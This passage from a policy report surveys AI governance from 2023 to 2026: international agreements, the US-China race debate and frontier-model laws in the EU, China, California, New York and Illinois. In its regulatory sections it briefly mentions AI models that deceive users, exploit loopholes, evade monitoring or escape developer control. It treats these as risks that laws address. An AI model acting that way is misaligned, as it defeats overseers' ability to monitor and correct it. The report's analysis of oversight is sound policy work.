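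China has never been a member, although the network tests models in Chinese. China had no similar national institute when the network began. A group of Chinese research bodies formed a counterpart in February 2025 but did not join the network.

In December 2025 the network's members dropped "safety" from its name, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator, and the ten members stayed the same. The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year.

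### The Council of Europe convention

The only treaty of the period came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United States, the UK and the EU all signed that day. China has not signed.

Under the text that the Council of Europe (2024) published, each party must make sure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must have procedures for assessing and reducing risks, give people a way to complain, and consider whether some uses need a ban. These are legal duties, but the exemptions are wide:

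- National defence is outside the convention altogether.
- States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests.
- It does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with people's rights.
- States must apply it to public authorities, but for private companies they may choose "other appropriate measures" instead of the convention's own principles.

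The research exemption excludes most of what a frontier developer does before releasing a model, including training models it may only ever use internally. The option for companies allows governments to take different approaches. Norway has chosen to apply the principles directly to private companies, the EU will rely on its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures.

Parties will have to report on their progress to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations and help to settle disputes amicably, but it has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone.

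More than two years after the signing ceremony, the convention is not yet in force and binds nobody. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe, and can take effect no sooner than three months after that. The Dutch government's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a treaty record, listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026 but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The EU is not a member state of the Council, so its ratification counts towards the five but not towards the three. Even if four more governments had ratified the next day, the convention could not have entered into force before February 2027.

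### Habits of cooperation or cheap promises

The agreements that included China asked the least of their signatories.

| Agreement | Which of the four took part | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | All four | Nobody |
| UN resolutions | All four, the EU through its member states | Nobody |
| Bletchley testing plan | US, UK, EU | National institutes, with companies' consent |
| Hiroshima code | US, UK, EU | The OECD publishes companies' own reports |
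| Institutes' network | US, UK, EU | Members compare test results |
| Council of Europe convention | US, UK, EU signed; only the EU has ratified | A conference of the parties, once in force |

This supports the sceptical view that governments could agree broadly because they had to give up nothing. Chatham House argues that the obstacles to anything firmer are structural. The United States has most of the leading companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no incentive to constrain them by treaty. China cannot accept outside access to its companies' confidential models and training methods. Bodies that work by consensus tend to settle on whatever the least willing member will accept. The convention fits this account, since governments signed it readily but were slow to ratify it.

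China's absence from the firmer agreements was only partly its own choice. The G7 is a closed group, and the governments in the testing plan intended to work with others that had "aligned interests". The table therefore reflects which partners the Western governments wanted as well as what China was willing to do.

The other reading is that non-binding texts built habits that later led to firmer arrangements. There is good evidence for this among allies. The British government gave its new institute £100 million over two years, a substantial sum for a regulator, although Chatham House points out that a large AI company spends more in a week. The group that wrote a testing plan in 2023 later supplied most of the founding members of a network that runs joint tests. Some participants at Bletchley said voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis, and California and the EU have since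 written safety frameworks into their rules for the largest developers.

It is harder to say how much of this the summits caused. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks before Seoul, so the commitments can account for at most nine of the twelve frameworks on METR's list. Several of those nine came out close to the Paris deadline, which suggests that the deadline mattered. Legislators might have required frameworks anyway, but it was easier to do so once a dozen companies had written them.

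A promise that requires little of its signatories can still lead to substantial work if it gives someone a budget and a job to do. The Bletchley Declaration was not binding, yet Bengio's scientific report and AISI both came out of the same summit and were still continuing three years later. The convention had the strongest text but has so far changed the least. These agreements created almost no shared work between the United States and China beyond the scientific report, so the two governments had little chance to get used to working together.

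Cooperation among allies also depended on the governments that had started it. Sunak lost office in July 2024. The Biden administration hosted the first meeting of the institutes' network in San Francisco that November, two weeks after the Democrats lost the presidential election.

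## Governments put competition first, 2025

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the federal government, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later Trump signed a replacement intended to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and the White House described Biden's requirements as onerous.

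The Biden administration also wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, argues that it saw AI as a race with no visible end, which the country could lead but not necessarily win. It therefore made sense to slow China down and still work on dangers that both countries faced. The Trump administration believes the race will have a winner, so it gives bias, privacy and misinformation little weight unless they affect who wins.

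### The Paris summit

France and India chaired the summit after Seoul, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. They called it the AI Action Summit and gave jobs, investment and access to AI at least as much attention as safety. JD Vance, the US vice-president, warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He also cautioned European governments against partnerships with authoritarian regimes. Fifteen months earlier, the United States and China had both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

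About 60 countries, including China, France and India, endorsed the final statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, as did the EU. The United States and the UK refused, for different reasons. The US government published no detailed explanation, but Vance had made clear that the administration disliked international rules that might hold back American companies. The British government said the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

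The prime minister's office denied that it was following Washington. Three days after the summit, the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in AISI's name, which fitted its stated reason for not signing. But it also wanted American investment, and Chatham House finds that it focused on this instead of the AI regulation it had promised. Security and investment may both have influenced the decision not to sign.

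The EU signed the Paris declaration but was also starting to put competition first. In April the European Commission published a plan to make Europe a global leader in AI, and the EU later delayed parts of its AI Act. Chatham House attributes the shift to pressure from industry, fear of an American backlash and worry about growth.

### The failed ban on state laws

American companies had begun to use the race with China as an argument against rules at home. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that a patchwork of state laws could undermine American leadership. Google asked for federal preemption, a national policy that would override state laws on frontier models. Senator Ted Cruz made a similar case at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", where he contrasted innovation with "European-style regulations".

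On 22 May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The United States had no federal law to replace them. State officials from both parties objected, and so did senators who wanted to protect children and musicians from misuse of AI. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

The margin overstates the opposition to the ban. Cruz himself voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed, and many senators who disliked this version would have accepted a national standard. Still, the race argument did not persuade a Republican Congress to override state rules without replacing them. The administration later tried other ways to preempt those rules.

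### Two plans in July

The White House published its AI Action Plan, subtitled "Winning the Race", on 23 July 2025. The plan proposed cutting regulation, building data centres faster, exporting complete packages of American chips and models to allies, and resisting Chinese influence in international bodies. It still addressed safety, calling for federal experts to test frontier models for national security risks.

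China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan three days later, at a conference in Shanghai. The plan called for co-operation through the United Nations, common standards and help for developing countries. Li Qiang, the premier, warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and he proposed a new world organisation for AI co-operation.

The difference was more in tone than in aims. Within weeks, China's government issued a policy on spreading AI through its economy that described the technology as "a new focus of international competition", according to Werbach. At a Politburo meeting in April, Xi Jinping had urged officials to master high-end chips and basic software, and warned of unprecedented risks. China had already softened some rules to help its developers. In 2023 its regulators dropped a plan to license every generative AI service in advance,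 but they kept security assessments and strict controls on content.

The American idea of winning was also partly commercial. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, described a contest between two "AI stacks", meaning the chips, models and software used together. He wanted American models on American hardware to handle as much of the world's AI use as possible. On this view, selling technology to a Chinese company can count as progress in the race, though a government that feared China would reach superintelligence first would be reluctant to sell China any.

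### The case against deregulation

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, takes national security as the goal and asks whether removing rules helps. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that it does. Under this doctrine, a country should get ahead first and deal with safety afterwards, because every month gained outweighs the risks that oversight would reduce.

The doctrine depends on three assumptions:

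- A burst of speed gives a country a lead that lasts.
- Regulation slows innovation enough to matter.
- Getting there first makes the country safer, even after counting the dangers of hurried development.

Removing AI rules to get ahead of rivals makes sense only if the lead lasts, the rules cause significant delay, and the technology does not endanger the country that owns it. If rivals catch up within months, the country has accepted lasting risks for a brief advantage. If the rules cause little delay, removing them gains little. And if the technology is dangerous to its owner, moving faster can reduce that country's security even when it produces a lead.

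### How large the American lead is

The best-known evidence that leads don't last comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, producing chess-style ratings. Abiri cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. With ratings of about 1,350, a 1.7% lead is roughly 23 points, so voters would prefer the American model about 53% of the time, down from about 65% in January 2024.

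Those figures are now out of date. Caixin Global (2026) reports the figure from Stanford's next edition. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the financial news company, publishes a separate measure. It appears in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) and, most recently, in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and measures the gap in months.

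| Who measured it | When | US lead over China |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | January 2024 | 9.3% |
| Stanford | February 2025 | 1.7% |
| Stanford | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | May 2026 | about 9% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Early October 2026 | about 3% |
| Epoch AI | Average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |

The latest figure for the gap between US and Chinese models is about 3%, although it was reported by a Chinese state newspaper. It does not continue the earlier fall from 9% to 2%, because the two series measure different things. In the spring of 2026, Stanford put the gap below 3%, while Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9% or more. One new model can move the figure by several points. Bloomberg's measure fell in June, when Zhipu's GLM-5.2 topped a coding ranking, and again after DeepSeek released a model in September.

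In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that a gap in months is easier to interpret but harder to measure, because companies release models at irregular intervals. Suppose an American company releases a model scoring 100 in January and another scoring 110 in July, and a Chinese company releases one scoring 105 in September. The Chinese model trails by eight months if we compare it with the January model and by two if we compare it with the July one. A straight line between the American scores gives a gap of five months. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University estimates the real gap at two to three months. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, which is a rough guide to China's position because many of its best models are open-weight.

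Abiri is right that the American lead is short, but the US has kept it. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese companies have repeatedly matched the level American companies had reached several months earlier. The value of this lead depends on what a country can do with a few months.

### Why rivals catch up

The United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China in the period Abiri studied, and in 2024 it attracted $109 billion in private AI investment, compared with China's $9.3 billion. He gives several reasons why this did not produce a larger gap. Developers keep finding cheaper methods, so the price of running a model as good as the original ChatGPT fell 280-fold in two years. Companies publish many of their models. Researchers also take their know-how with them when they move between employers and countries, and 47%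 of the top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China.

His best-known example is DeepSeek, which in January 2025 matched a leading OpenAI model after a training run that reportedly cost $6 million, against about $100 million for American competitors. He acknowledges that full development probably cost much more. The essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also disputes the idea that DeepSeek showed a Chinese advantage in efficiency. Developers in both countries benefit from better methods, so efficiency alone need not close the gap.

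Chinese companies also learn directly from American models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated ways of doing this (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Anthropic has also complained about the practice (Seth, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, 2026), though Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls it wants.

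Holding back one Chinese company might not preserve the American lead for long. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers.

### What regulation costs

Abiri argues that well-designed rules can speed up innovation by making companies' obligations predictable. When the UK's financial regulator let companies test new products under supervision, authorisation took 40% less time than usual. The US Food and Drug Administration cut its median review time for new drugs from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress changed its funding and procedures. IBM reported that common standards for recording the origin of data cut the time it needed to clear data for use in AI by more than half.

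Most of this evidence comes from other industries. Faster drug reviews show that a well-funded regulator works faster than a poorly funded one, but not that companies move faster with a regulator than without one. The companies that joined the British scheme may already have been more promising than those that didn't. The survey in which 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, though Abiri presents it as evidence about AI regulation.

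He is more convincing on Europe. Drawing on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, he attributes its weakness in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. If she is right, repealing digital laws would not give Europe an American-style AI industry. He also accepts that bad rules can be expensive, citing the US banking reforms after the 2008 financial crisis, which raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest.

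China's experience shows how much the design of a rule matters. Its 2023 rules for generative AI delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while officials completed a security assessment. This undermines the claim that Chinese developers face no regulation, but it also shows that regulation can cause long delays. Once companies knew what documents to submit, most leading Chinese models got through the process within weeks.

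If the United States is seven months ahead, a rule that delays its developers by two weeks uses up about 7% of the lead, while one that delays them by six months uses up about 86%. People who argue for deregulation because of the race therefore need to show how long a particular rule delays development. A duty to publish a safety framework would probably cause a delay much shorter than six months.

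### Whether speed makes a country safer

Abiri addresses the third assumption by considering dangers over different periods. Cheap fake images and cyberattacks already cause harm. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved American share prices. Governments can respond by requiring labels that record where an image came from or by making platforms liable for foreseeable harm. Both measures depend on regulation.

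Biological weapons are a worse danger over the next few years. A government can make sellers of synthetic DNA screen their orders and can require tests of models that might help someone make a pathogen. These precautions have to come before the release of an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the model once people have downloaded it. Abiri fears that, in the longer run, hurried developers will lose control of AGI.

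Supporters of racing reply that democracies need to build AGI first so that authoritarian governments don't shape it. Abiri answers that a rival may steal or copy the system, so a developer with poor security can lose its lead as soon as it wins the race. This is a strong argument for security rules in particular, since protecting a model from theft makes it safer and helps the developer keep its lead.

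Another argument is that researchers need access to the most advanced models to learn how to make them safe. Abiri replies that researchers already have models that deceive users and exploit loopholes, and still struggle to correct them. He also points out that regulation need not stop research. After a voluntary pause, scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, in 1975 agreed on safety levels for recombinant DNA experiments. The work continued under those levels for decades without a documented public health incident.

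Abiri is less persuasive about first-mover advantages. Some advocates of speed argue that a self-improving AI would keep extending its owner's lead, while discoveries about safety would spread to everyone. Abiri cites the ban on chemical weapons as a case where early rules worked well, but chemical weapons do not help their owners invent better ones.

### When a few months matter

If an American company is seven months ahead of a Chinese rival and its newest models make its research three times as fast, it will do 21 months' worth of research at the old speed before the rival reaches the point where it is now. The rival will still be seven months behind, but the difference in capability will be three times as large. A lead that mattered little in 2024 could therefore become decisive.

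The same example uses numbers to illustrate Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead can give a company time to work on safety. If the company spends three of its seven months making its models safer, it can still do 12 months' worth of research in the other four. It might not choose to do this, and a rival that steals the new model will catch up at once. But Abiri's argument that a short lead isn't worth much is weaker if AI speeds up AI research. In December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer wrote in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that recent evidence suggested powerful AI might arrive sooner than people had thought.

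Limits on computing power may also make the lead last longer. Epoch AI found that in one recent year Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Zhipu, now also known as Z.AI, had planned to release its next flagship model in November. People familiar with the matter said new US restrictions on overseas data centres could delay it until 2027. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

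These are forecasts from anonymous sources, and companies have worked around shortages before. The same week, Z.AI released a smaller model that it said performed as well as models three or four times its size. Abiri also cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no sign that export controls had reduced their innovation. But the study measured research spending and patents, not whether Chinese developers could get enough chips to train frontier models.

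The hardest objection to restraint is that China might not reciprocate. American officials have said that authoritarian governments would ignore a global pause, and Beijing has warned against any framework that might contain its AI progress. But the objection applies mainly to rules that cause long delays. Protecting models from theft and learning about accidents are useful to a country whatever its rivals do.

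tilmanr and Schaeffer ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. They separate what China can do with its own chips, data and researchers from what it gets from the United States, including through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. If Chinese developers depend heavily on American models, an American slowdown would slow them too, because they would have less to copy. If they depend mostly on their own work, they could overtake. One source told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation had contributed to the delay of Z.AI's flagship, which suggests that some Chinese companies do depend on American models. Distillation therefore weakens the case for racing in two ways, since it shortens the lead that speed can win and reduces the danger of slowing down.

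### What China is racing for

Whether China would overtake the United States also depends on its goals. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) argues that there is little evidence that China is making a determined effort to beat the United States to AGI or superintelligence, and that Americans did much to create the story of such a race. Werbach likewise finds that AGI is less central to leading Chinese developers' thinking, and that China treats AI as a means to other ends. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a "fast follow" strategy, in which China works to catch up in chips while using its strength in manufacturing and other applications.

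Other evidence suggests that China is competing on AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as his company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company was working towards superintelligence. In 2018 Xi told officials to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies, and in 2025 the computer scientist Gao Wen called AI a "strategic commanding height" in the competition between major powers. The forum post *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* collects failed predictions by people who thought China lacked the resources or the interest to compete on AGI.

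Chinese officials deliberate in secret, so outsiders have to infer the government's aims from speeches, rules and spending. The evidence fits a government that cares most about adoption and self-sufficiency, alongside some companies that openly want AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is therefore stronger about the government than about the industry. The government's aims could change in response to American behaviour, as Rendall and colleagues warn, or because Chinese companies come close to superintelligence.

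### Beyond the two leading countries

In *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026), a University of Cambridge researcher makes a different objection, that arguments about who is ahead hide what everyone else is doing. His team analysed 1,041 policy documents produced over a decade by nine international bodies, including the African Union, NATO and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). They expected these organisations to split between American and Chinese approaches, but found similar priorities, such as accountability for algorithms, data protection and help for workers.

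The methods differed. For example, to make AI decisions open to challenge, APEC emphasises giving human officials final authority, while ASEAN wants people to know when AI has affected a decision about them. The African Union asks for explanations that make sense in local terms. Turbov calls such rules functionally equivalent because they serve the same purpose in different ways. Interoperability and mutual recognition are based on the same idea.

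He expects this kind of agreement to survive political changes better than a negotiated deal, because each organisation arrived at its priorities independently. Such an agreement also gives influence to countries without leading AI companies. ASEAN works with the United States on standards, with China on its governance initiative and with India on infrastructure, so it can help set the terms of discussion without joining any side.

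Similar priorities on paper are weaker evidence of co-operation than Turbov suggests, as the Bletchley Declaration showed. His examples also mostly concern how governments and companies use AI, whereas the dispute over racing concerns how companies develop frontier models. Indonesia can require a bank to tell customers about an algorithm, but it can't make an American or Chinese laboratory delay a training run. Chatham House adds that many developing countries depend on American or Chinese technology and put access to it ahead of strict rules. These countries have more power over how people use AI within their borders, and they could gain more by bargaining together over access to their markets.

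## What the EU, China, the US and the UK require of AI developers by December 2026

Governments have adopted more binding rules for AI developers even while talking about winning the AI race. As of December 2026, the EU, China and California have laws in force for companies that train or offer general-purpose models. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government relies on companies' voluntary promises, and the UK relies on laws that Parliament wrote for other purposes.

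### The European Union

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, even one with no office in Europe. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can produce language, images or video. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes in any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission may also apply the label to a smaller model that it considers equally powerful.

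California's threshold for training compute is ten times as high as the EU's. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The developer of a new model that size would have to meet the EU's strictest duties but none of California's.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free open-source models can skip the documentation and the explanations, unless the model has systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by attacking their safeguards. They must reduce the risks they find and protect the models from theft. After release, they must track and report serious incidents.

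The Act does not specify how much testing is enough, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter names four risks that developers of the most powerful models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer that signs this chapter writes a safety framework, decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time of its release.

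Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese frontier developer. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance by other means, and the Commission has told them to expect more requests for information.

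The duties for new models began in August 2025, a year before anyone could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

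These powers depend on a model reaching the market. The Act exempts research and development before that point, and lawyers disagree about how far it covers a model that a company uses only internally. This could become a serious gap, because a company can benefit greatly from a powerful model, or lose control of it, without selling access.

In the summer of 2026 the EU postponed a different part of the Act, the main rules for "high-risk" systems. These are systems that governments and companies use for sensitive decisions, such as whom to hire or who gets a loan, and systems inside products such as medical devices. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The high-risk rules would have applied six days later. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's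 communications regulator, AKOS, explains the new timetable.

| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Enforcement against general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | No change |

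Employers, banks and manufacturers gained more from the delay than frontier developers did. Some of the changes made the Act stricter. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists new prohibitions and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office. Since 2 December, the Act has banned AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. The AI Office also gained authority over many products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so one European regulator now supervises both the model and the company's chatbot built on it.

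### China

China regulates AI through rules for particular services instead of a single AI statute. The most important are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They cover anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including foreign companies. They set no computing threshold, so the procedure is much the same for a small chatbot and a frontier model. But they exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so a laboratory could train a very dangerous model for its own use without being covered.

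Before launch, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers nearly every public chatbot. The company tests its own model and submits the results to the CAC's local office, which runs its own checks and passes the application to Beijing. An app that uses an already registered model goes through a shorter procedure. The CAC had registered more than 700 services by the end of 2025.

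China's cybersecurity standards committee described what the assessment measures in a 2024 technical document, which it later turned into a national standard. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and copyright infringement. Reviewers draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and the model must answer at least 90% of them acceptably. It must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer.

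A company could pass that test with a model that refused to discuss anything sensitive. The standard therefore also includes questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, and allows it to refuse no more than 5% of them. The authorities want chatbots that discuss politics in an approved way, which is harder to engineer than a chatbot that refuses to discuss it. The Interim Measures require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state.

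After launch, a provider that discovers illegal content must remove it, correct the model and tell the authorities. Since September 2025, providers have also had to give their models' output two labels, one that users can see or hear and one in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Social media platforms must check for the metadata label and warn users when a post appears to be AI-generated. Since July 2026, providers of chatbots that imitate human companions have had to make clear that the user is talking to a machine, and to protect children and people who become dependent on the chatbot.

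China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. A new article commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power, improving ethical rules and monitoring risks more closely. It gives developers no specific new duty, but the amendments raised the maximum fine for the worst breaches of network security to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), and managers can be personally liable for up to 1 million yuan.

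The CAC enforces most of these rules together with the police and other ministries. The Interim Measures set no fines of their own and refer to existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. The CAC can also suspend a service or have a foreign one blocked, which is probably a stronger deterrent than fines.

China relies mostly on voluntary guidance to address the risks that worry Western safety researchers. Version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which official cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025, discusses models that help people make weapons, the misuse of open-weight models and the loss of human control. It recommends testing and ways to intervene, but sets no penalties. The law requires a Chinese developer to check whether its chatbot insults national heroes, but checking whether the chatbot could help someone build a biological weapon is largely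 voluntary.

### California, New York and Illinois

By contrast, three American state laws, California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315, focus on catastrophes and do not regulate political speech. All three cover frontier developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and reserve their heaviest duties for "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

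The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes later training as well as the original run in its count of training operations. If a company takes a model that needed 9 × 10²⁵ operations and improves it with another 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies.

When New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced most of the act with California's approach, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The two states now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

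The three laws share a definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
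- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The March amendments to New York's law set the threshold at 50 people. Older summaries and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) give it as 100.

A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous abilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also publish a transparency report, including a summary of its risk assessments, before or when it releases a model. It may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but must explain the omissions where it can.

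The state laws are clearer than the EU's about models that stay inside the company. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades the people and software monitoring it. New York and Illinois also expect a confidential summary of the developer's assessments of these risks every three months, unless the developer arranges another schedule.

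After release, all frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state. New York counts the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign government copied the most advanced model in the country and nobody came to harm, the developer would normally have no duty under this law to report it. By contrast, a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can trigger a report before anyone is hurt, if it does so outside a test and the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

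The states differ more in how they supervise developers.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Registration of large developers | No | Every two years | Every year |
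| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Only each state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. New York's new office can also write detailed regulations, a power California did not give its agency. The New York office will charge large developers for its running costs, and a privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that New York had opened registration.

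Illinois is the first state to require someone other than the developer to check compliance. From 2028, an independent auditor with expertise in frontier safety will examine each large developer every year. The auditor will report whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explain any failures and assess its internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, forbids financial ties between auditor and developer and any payment that depends on the result. It gives the auditor access to unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them at its offices and may restrict note-taking.

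The three laws require a company to say what it will do and then do it, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it breaks its own framework. This makes the promises that companies made in Seoul legally binding, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Many promised only to consider a pause, which will be easy to comply with. None of the laws sets a maximum level of risk or lets a regulator block a dangerous model, and even the auditor will not decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

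The rules for smaller companies are a second weak point. A start-up that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million must publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but the penalty clauses in New York and Illinois apply only to large developers. A revenue threshold spares young companies heavy paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of what a model can do. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law.

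### Washington

No federal law imposes similar duties on developers, and the Trump administration has tried to remove the states' duties. After the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws in July 2025, Trump used an executive order that December to tell federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress in a policy framework to preempt state rules, including those on how companies develop AI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought the laws in California and New York could be prime targets.

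An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress can override state laws and courts can strike them down, but neither had done so to any of the three by December 2026. Illinois passed its law in July despite strong opposition from the administration.

Lawyers disagree about whether the states are creating the patchwork that OpenAI warned of in 2025. Levi and colleagues see one emerging, whereas Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the three laws similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice. The definitions and frameworks support the second view. A developer can write one framework for all three states, although it must still deal with different agencies and, in Illinois, pay for an audit.

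In the US, an executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for federal review of companies' frontier models. The government did not initially publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to Trump on 9 September, praised the attempt to make AI safe but objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. If the terms are secret, outsiders cannot know which models the government reviews or what happens when one fails.

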